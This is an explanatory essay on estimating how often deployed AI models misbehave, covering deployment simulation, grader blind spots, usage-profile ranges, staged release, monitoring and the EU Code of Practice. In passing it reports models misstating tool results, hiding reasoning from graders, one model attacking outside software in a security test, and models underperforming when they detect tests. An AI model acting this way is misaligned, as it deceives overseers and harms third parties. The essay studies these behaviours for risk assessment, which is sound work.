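About 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The margin is wide, but the real rates varied by a factor of about 10,000, so the estimates could still separate common misbehaviour from rare. The estimated rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was also close to the real rate, although the models in the original chats had never done it.

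The paper by Williams and colleagues compares the public and private data for three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. These seem to be geometric averages, which give less weight to very large errors. For the 20 forecasts in the GPT-5.4 table, the geometric average is also about 1.75, but the ordinary average is 2.6 because of the large error for calculator hacking. With WildChat, the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

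WildChat consists mostly of short chats with older models. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour they link most closely to agents, such as misstating tool results. They put these errors at about 37 times those for the other kinds, but they calculated that figure from raw ratios, which can become enormous when one of the rates is close to zero. The figure can't be typical, since they also report an average error of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six.

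Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 for misalignment but roughly tripled for uncertainty that the model had concealed.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the order was nearly the same as in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. They don't know which. They acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured its own company's models. A second judge gave almost the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

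### What the method still assumes

Deployment simulation replaces a guess about use with a sample, but the sample supports a forecast only under several assumptions.

**Next month's users resemble last month's.** The largest error from this source was about 2.5 for GPT-5.4, but Williams and colleagues warn that this doesn't show what would happen after a large change in a model's abilities. If a new model can make phone calls, no earlier conversation contains a request that uses that ability. People may also start asking for things the old model always refused.

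**The old model's earlier answers don't matter.** If the old model misunderstood a question and the user replied angrily, the new model has to answer an angry message that it might never have provoked. In preliminary experiments, the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. The 2.5 reflects this problem too, because GPT-5.4's own conversations contained its own earlier answers. But problems that build up over a long conversation could still depend on which model wrote the earlier turns.

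**The grader makes the same mistakes before and after release.** If it misses half of all cases both times, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 will match a measured rate of 10 although the true rate is 20, so the fifth step can't reveal the error. Comparisons between models also assume that the grader works equally well on both. This is doubtful for Sol and Astra, because OpenAI's grader for misaligned behaviour reads the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did. If the grader caught 90% of Sol's serious cases and 60% of Astra's (invented figures), Astra would have about 30% fewer serious cases than Sol, not 53% fewer.

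**The behaviour is common enough to appear in the sample.** OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, a failure slightly rarer than that would happen about 12,000 times a day. To estimate rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, as in importance sampling. This works only if the records contain the kind of conversation in which the failure can occur.

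The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. For GPT-5.4, the team concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 answers. At that rate, 700,000 conversations should contain about 20 cases, and almost certainly at least 10, so the conclusion depends on the audit finding every kind that appears at least 10 times. The evidence that it would is a later audit of a simulated GPT-5.1, which found calculator hacking. That is the only new kind the team knows of in these releases, and it was relatively common.

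Rare situations can have very different failure rates from ordinary ones. The grader flagged 0.063% of Astra's simulated coding tasks for serious misbehaviour. In a test described in the Astra system card, the UK AI Security Institute gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, it took malicious actions such as attacking outside software projects, all within a simulation. The two rates measure different things, and Astra may have detected that the second test was artificial. But a sample of employees' everyday coding work would contain few such situations, if any.

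### From prevalence to harm

Even a perfect forecast of prevalence gives only the probability of failure per use, not the probability that a failure causes harm. In a million answers at GPT-5.4's measured rates, there would be 37 unsafe answers about self-harm and 3,223 invented facts. Suppose that one in 50 of the unsafe answers contributes to a serious injury, but only one in 100,000 of the invented facts does. The unsafe answers would then contribute to more than 20 times as many serious injuries, despite being rarer. The simulation can't estimate how often either failure leads to injury, because the records end when the conversation does.

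Some flagged answers may also never reach a user. OpenAI's forecasts of disallowed content for GPT-5.6 Sol cover what the model produces, and separate safeguards can block an answer before the user sees it. Estimating harm would require knowing how often they do. An agent, however, may do damage before anyone reads its answer, for example by deleting files.

Prevalence also doesn't show how misbehaviour is spread among users. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional dependence in about 321 of every million answers. Those 321 answers could go to 321 people who each dismiss one odd remark, or to three lonely people who each hear the same thing about a hundred times. The measured rate would be the same in both cases because the grader judges each answer separately.

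## What can be claimed when the pattern of use is uncertain

Deployment simulation needs a record of recent conversations with similar users. A company launching its first chatbot has no such record, and a company whose new model can do new things only has conversations with models that couldn't do them. Both companies can still make claims about risk if they assume less about how people will use the model, control how it is used, or rely on an argument that depends less on how often each use occurs.

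### Separate rates for each task

A developer can publish a failure rate for each kind of task, and each customer can then weight those rates by its own mix of tasks without knowing how other customers use the system. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of summaries, 1% of translations and 10% of legal questions. A translation agency whose work is 90% translations and 10% summaries can expect a failure rate of 0.91%. A law firm that divides its use equally between legal questions and summaries can expect 5.05%.

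*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) measured how evenly models from five families performed across the subdomains of 19 benchmarks. Evenness differed greatly between benchmarks, and the paper recommends publishing its measure of evenness, Harmony, next to the average score. A buyer who saw a low value would know not to rely on the average, but would still need the failure rate in each subdomain to calculate their own.

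Estimating a separate rate for each task requires more testing. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 clean tests support an upper limit of 0.1% for one task, so 24 tasks need 72,000. If the developer wants 95% confidence that all 24 limits hold together, each task needs about 6,200 clean tests, or nearly 150,000 in total. Each rate still assumes a mix of wordings and languages within its task. A small firm may also know less about its future use than the developer does. A regulator who wants to estimate the total harm from all customers still needs usage weights for all of them.

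### A range over plausible profiles

An assessor who can't give exact shares may be able to give limits for them. This table does so for the three tasks above, with invented limits.

| Task | Failure rate | Limits on share of use | Share in the best mix | Share in the worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.1% | 60% to 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Translations | 1% | 5% to 30% | 9% | 30% |
| Legal questions | 10% | 1% to 10% | 1% | 10% |
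| Overall failure rate | | | 0.28% | 1.36% |

To find the worst mix, the assessor first gives every task its lowest share, and these shares add up to 66% of use. The assessor gives the remaining 34% to the task that fails most often until it reaches its upper limit, and then to the next. Legal questions get 9 percentage points and translations get the other 25. To find the best mix, the assessor allocates the 34% in the opposite order, starting with the task that fails least often.

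The company can then claim a failure rate between 0.28% and 1.36% without choosing a single profile. With no limits on the shares, the range would be 0.1% to 10%. The calculation also shows that the share of legal questions is the most worth measuring. If the company learned that legal questions made up exactly 3% of use, the range would shrink to between 0.46% and 0.67%. Learning that translations made up exactly 15% would only narrow it to between about 0.3% and 1.2%.

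The company can compare two models even when their ranges overlap. Suppose a second model fails 20% less often on each task. Its range is 0.22% to 1.09%, which overlaps heavily with the first model's, but the second model fails less often under every possible mix. The company should therefore compare the models under the same mix each time.

The range depends on the list of tasks as well as the limits. If 1% of use is for tasks the company never listed, and the system always fails on them, the upper end rises to about 2.35%.

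Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give a formula for deriving limits from a usage log. If m of M logged uses belong to a task, its expected share lies between these two values:

lower limit = m / (M + s)

upper limit = (m + s) / (M + s)

Here s is the weight of the assessor's starting belief, counted in imaginary observations. If 2 of 98 uses are legal questions and s is 2, the limits on the share of legal questions are 2% and 4%. With 200 legal questions in 9,998 uses, they are 2.00% and 2.02%. These limits only cover disagreement about the starting belief. With a log of 98 uses, chance variation in which uses were recorded would alone justify a range from about 0.2% to 7%. Neither calculation accounts for changes in use after the log ends.

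Tunctürk and colleagues varied the usage profile for a system in which three language models read a European Chemicals Agency page about a substance. The models vote on which official hazard statements the page contains. Assuming that 20% of requests concern substances with one hazard statement and the rest concern substances with several, they estimated a failure probability between 3.6% and 6.2%. When they allowed that share to be anywhere from 5% to 35%, the range widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. They conclude that, for these assumed limits, the test evidence about the models contributed more uncertainty than the profile did.

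That conclusion may not carry over to a chatbot. The failure rates for the two kinds of substance differed by only a few percentage points, so the share of each kind could not matter much. The experiment also used just nine substances, each submitted ten times to each model. When the researchers counted each substance once instead of treating the repeats as independent, the range with fixed shares widened to between 4.8% and 41%.

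Their two categories would also be hard to use in practice because they are based on a substance's number of hazard statements, which is part of the answer the system is supposed to find. To sort incoming requests, a company would need something it can see beforehand, such as the size of the molecule. A chatbot profile with a category such as "questions from people in a crisis" has the same problem.

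A set of profiles can also help testers decide what to test. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) warns that a testing plan that is best for one profile may do badly under another. In its numerical example, planning for the wrong profile produced much less reliable software than the best plan would have, while a plan designed for the whole range of profiles did reasonably well under all of them.

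Some differences between tests and use don't appear in any list of tasks. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes judging a model by its worst performance over a set of plausible distributions, with parameters that control how bad the worst case can be. A tester with some graded examples from real use can adjust the parameters until the calculated worst case matches the model's performance on those examples. Without such examples, the tester has to choose the parameters by judgement, so the result still depends on an assumption about use.

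### A claim about named users

An assessor can also limit a claim to one group of users. Zhao's example is an assistant that answers customers' questions about their bills. It can read a summary of the customer's account and the company's policies, and it can recommend passing a case to a human, but it can't change the account. The company accepts the assistant only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in a billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%.

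The table explains the parts of the claim. Some changes in its last column are invented examples of the kinds Zhao lists.

| Part of the claim | What the company must specify | Change that could require a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | How often each kind of dispute arises, in which languages and circumstances | A new tariff causes a new kind of dispute |
| One conversation | That it starts with a new dispute and ends with an answer, a handover to a human, the customer giving up, or a set limit | The assistant starts remembering earlier conversations |
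| Serious failure | A written severity scale, on which level 3 includes materially wrong advice, revealing private account details, and falsely reporting that a dispute is resolved | A new scale or a new judge |
| Version of the service | The model, its standing instructions, document search, filters and permissions | A model update |
| Period | A review date | The date passes |

The definition of a conversation must state how each ending counts. If every handover to a human counted as a success, an assistant that handed over every dispute would pass.

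The 2.5% is the highest failure probability the company will tolerate, and the 95% is the strength of evidence it requires. 119 independent test conversations would be enough if none of them had a serious failure.

In Zhao's illustration, the estimate is 1.8%, but the company doesn't accept the assistant because the upper bound is 2.9%, above the limit of 2.5%. The true probability could still be 2.5% or lower. About 12 serious failures in 670 independent conversations would give this estimate and upper bound. If the failure rate in testing stayed at 1.8%, a total of roughly 1,400 conversations would bring the bound below 2.5%.

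Repeated attempts to pass the test weaken the guarantee. Suppose a company tests ten versions, each with a true failure probability of 2.5%, and releases the first one that passes. Each version has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing, so if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Zhao therefore wants rules for repeated assessment, but leaves them to future research.

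When one part of the claim changes, some of the old evidence may still be usable. If only the mix of disputes changes, the company can reweight its results, provided it tested every kind of dispute. If the severity scale changes, it can rescore the old conversations, but after a model update it has to run new ones.

All of Zhao's numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has validated his method as a whole. A real company would need to base its limit on the failure probability, here 2.5%, on the consequences of failure. With 100,000 disputes a month, a probability just under that limit would mean almost 2,500 serious failures a month. That might be acceptable if the failures are billing errors that the company corrects quickly, but not if they disclose people's addresses.

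A claim this precise covers very little. It gives no information about the same model's answers to medical questions, or about customers who try to trick the assistant into revealing other people's accounts. Zhao treats such attacks as a separate security problem. He also accepts that the data may sometimes support only a cautious bound, or no claim at all.

### Restricting use

A company can control use instead of predicting it. The billing assistant could filter out questions that aren't about a bill. Suppose 5% of messages are off topic and the filter misses one in fifty of those. Then the off-topic messages that reach the model make up 0.1% of all messages, so they can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, however badly the model handles them. That limit is useful if the company tolerates a failure rate of 2.5%, but not if it needs 1 in 100,000. A rule in the terms of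 service wouldn't justify this limit, because customers can ignore it.

A company can also restrict who has access, or release a model in stages. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists staged access among its examples of safety measures. According to the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (online copy from the Future of Life Institute), a company might limit API access to vetted users, expand access gradually as it monitors the results, or hold back the model's weights at first.

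By the 3/n rule, a first stage with n uses and no failures justifies an upper limit of 3/n on the failure probability. A second stage with k times as many uses could then have up to 3k expected failures within that limit. For a tenfold expansion this is 30 failures, whether the first stage had a thousand uses or a million. Doubling the number of uses at each stage reduces this to 6, but a company would then need about ten expansions to grow a thousandfold instead of three.

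This calculation assumes that the new users resemble the old ones, which is less likely if the old ones were vetted. If a company first gives a model to hospital researchers it has checked, and none of them tries to make a weapon, the company has learned almost nothing about what the public will try. It could still learn how often the model makes mistakes in the researchers' ordinary work, and perhaps red-team its safeguards before the wider release.

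Restrictions also make a general-purpose system less useful. Vetting excludes honest users who have no institution to vouch for them, and a narrow product can't help customers with unexpected problems. A company that releases the weights loses control of them because it can't recall downloaded copies.

### What monitoring detects too late

Staged release relies on the company noticing problems before it expands access. The Code's examples of monitoring include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. These methods work well for frequent mistakes that users recognise and can undo. For example, a customer who gets the wrong bill will probably complain and can get a refund.

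Monitoring takes much longer to detect rare failures. Suppose a system has a million uses a day and reviewers check a random 1,000 of them. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses happens ten times a day, but the reviewers can expect to see one only every 100 days. By then, about 1,000 will have occurred. Automated graders can check every conversation, but only for failures they have been set up to recognise.

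If a single event can cause a catastrophe, even immediate detection comes too late to prevent the first one. Other harms take time to appear. A criminal may use stolen data months after a chatbot helped steal it, and a patient who took a wrong dose may never connect the illness with the chatbot's answer.

The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the European AI Office. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so they don't limit how long a problem can go unnoticed.

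### Arguing from capability

A developer may not need to estimate how often people will attempt deliberate misuse. If a model doesn't improve anyone's chance of completing a harmful task, it doesn't increase the expected number of successes for any given number of attempts.

In practice, tests can at best show that the improvement is small. Suppose a developer can justify the claim that a model raises an attacker's chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points. With 2,000 attempts a year, the model adds at most 0.2 successes, and with 20,000 it adds at most 2. In the earlier example, where the chance of success rose by one percentage point, the same numbers of attempts added 20 and 200. The number of attempts still changes the result by a factor of ten, but the limit on the increase keeps the result small. For a crime that could kill thousands of people, 0.2 extra successes a year would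 still be far too many.

The developer has replaced an assumption about use with the assumption that nobody will get much more out of the model than the testers did. This may be wrong, because attackers may have better tools or more time, and a model may perform below its ability when it detects a test. People may also attempt a crime because they wrongly believe that AI will help. If 1,000 extra people each make two attempts, and the model leaves the chance of success at 1% per attempt, there will be 20 more successes on average.

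This argument also doesn't apply to accidents. A model that is bad at medicine is of little use to a poisoner, but it may give patients more wrong doses than a better model would.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice bases company safety frameworks on model capabilities. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to defining measurable tiers, based on capabilities, for the main risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They can also include risk estimates or a model's tendencies in the definitions. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The framework must describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the company must include a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model, later improvements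 in its capabilities, and ways around the safeguards. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories and notes that xAI signed only the safety chapter.

While a model is below a capability tier, the company can argue that it can't help attackers enough for their number to matter. Once the model reaches the tier, the company has to rely on safeguards instead. A model's inability limits every attacker, but safeguards that stop 99% of attempts to get help may not stop a persistent one, so they may reduce the added risk by less than a hundredfold. The company therefore again needs to know how many people will try and how they will behave.

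A tier also doesn't distinguish between a model with 1,000 vetted users and an equally capable one that is open to the public. The Code lists the number of users and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of risk that companies must consider. But a company that defines its tiers by capability alone can assign a model to a tier without estimating any of these.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks. This could distinguish two equally capable models if one refuses harmful requests more reliably. However, a safety benchmark can't measure how many times people will attempt misuse either.

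### What the EU Code requires

The Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. For each large-scale risk they identify, signatories commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm with methods that are at least state of the art. These estimates may be qualitative, such as a label of "moderate" or "critical", or a matrix entry that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. They may also be numerical, such as a range of percentages for probability and a range of damage in euros.

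Before releasing a model, the company must also write a report for the AI Office, which includes:

- how people have used the model and how the company expects them to use it
- the company's assumptions and uncertainties about use, and about how others will build the model into products
- why it considers the risks acceptable, and under which foreseeable conditions that justification would fail.

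The Code gives a material change in use as one example of a reason to update the report. The company must in any case update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. The Code shares several elements with Zhao's claim, including stated conditions of use and triggers for reassessment, but it doesn't require his numerical bound on the failure probability or a list of tasks with their frequencies.

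AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the Code's requirements for modelling and estimating risk a major advance over current practice. Writing down assumptions about use does let a regulator challenge them. But the article overstates the Code when it says estimates must quantify probability and severity, since a company can comply without giving any numbers.

A good reason to accept likelihoods stated in words is that a percentage could suggest knowledge that nobody has, for example about the risk of a first AI-assisted biological attack. But "unlikely" could mean 1% to one company and 20% to another, and nobody can multiply it by a number of users or check it against later events. A company could avoid much of this problem by stating the range of probabilities each word stands for, and the period and number of users it covers. The AI Office could then ask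 whether a risk that was unlikely with a million users is still unlikely with a billion.

The Code requires companies to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. These summaries cover the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, so the public could read that a risk is "unlikely" without seeing the assumptions about use that led to that judgment.
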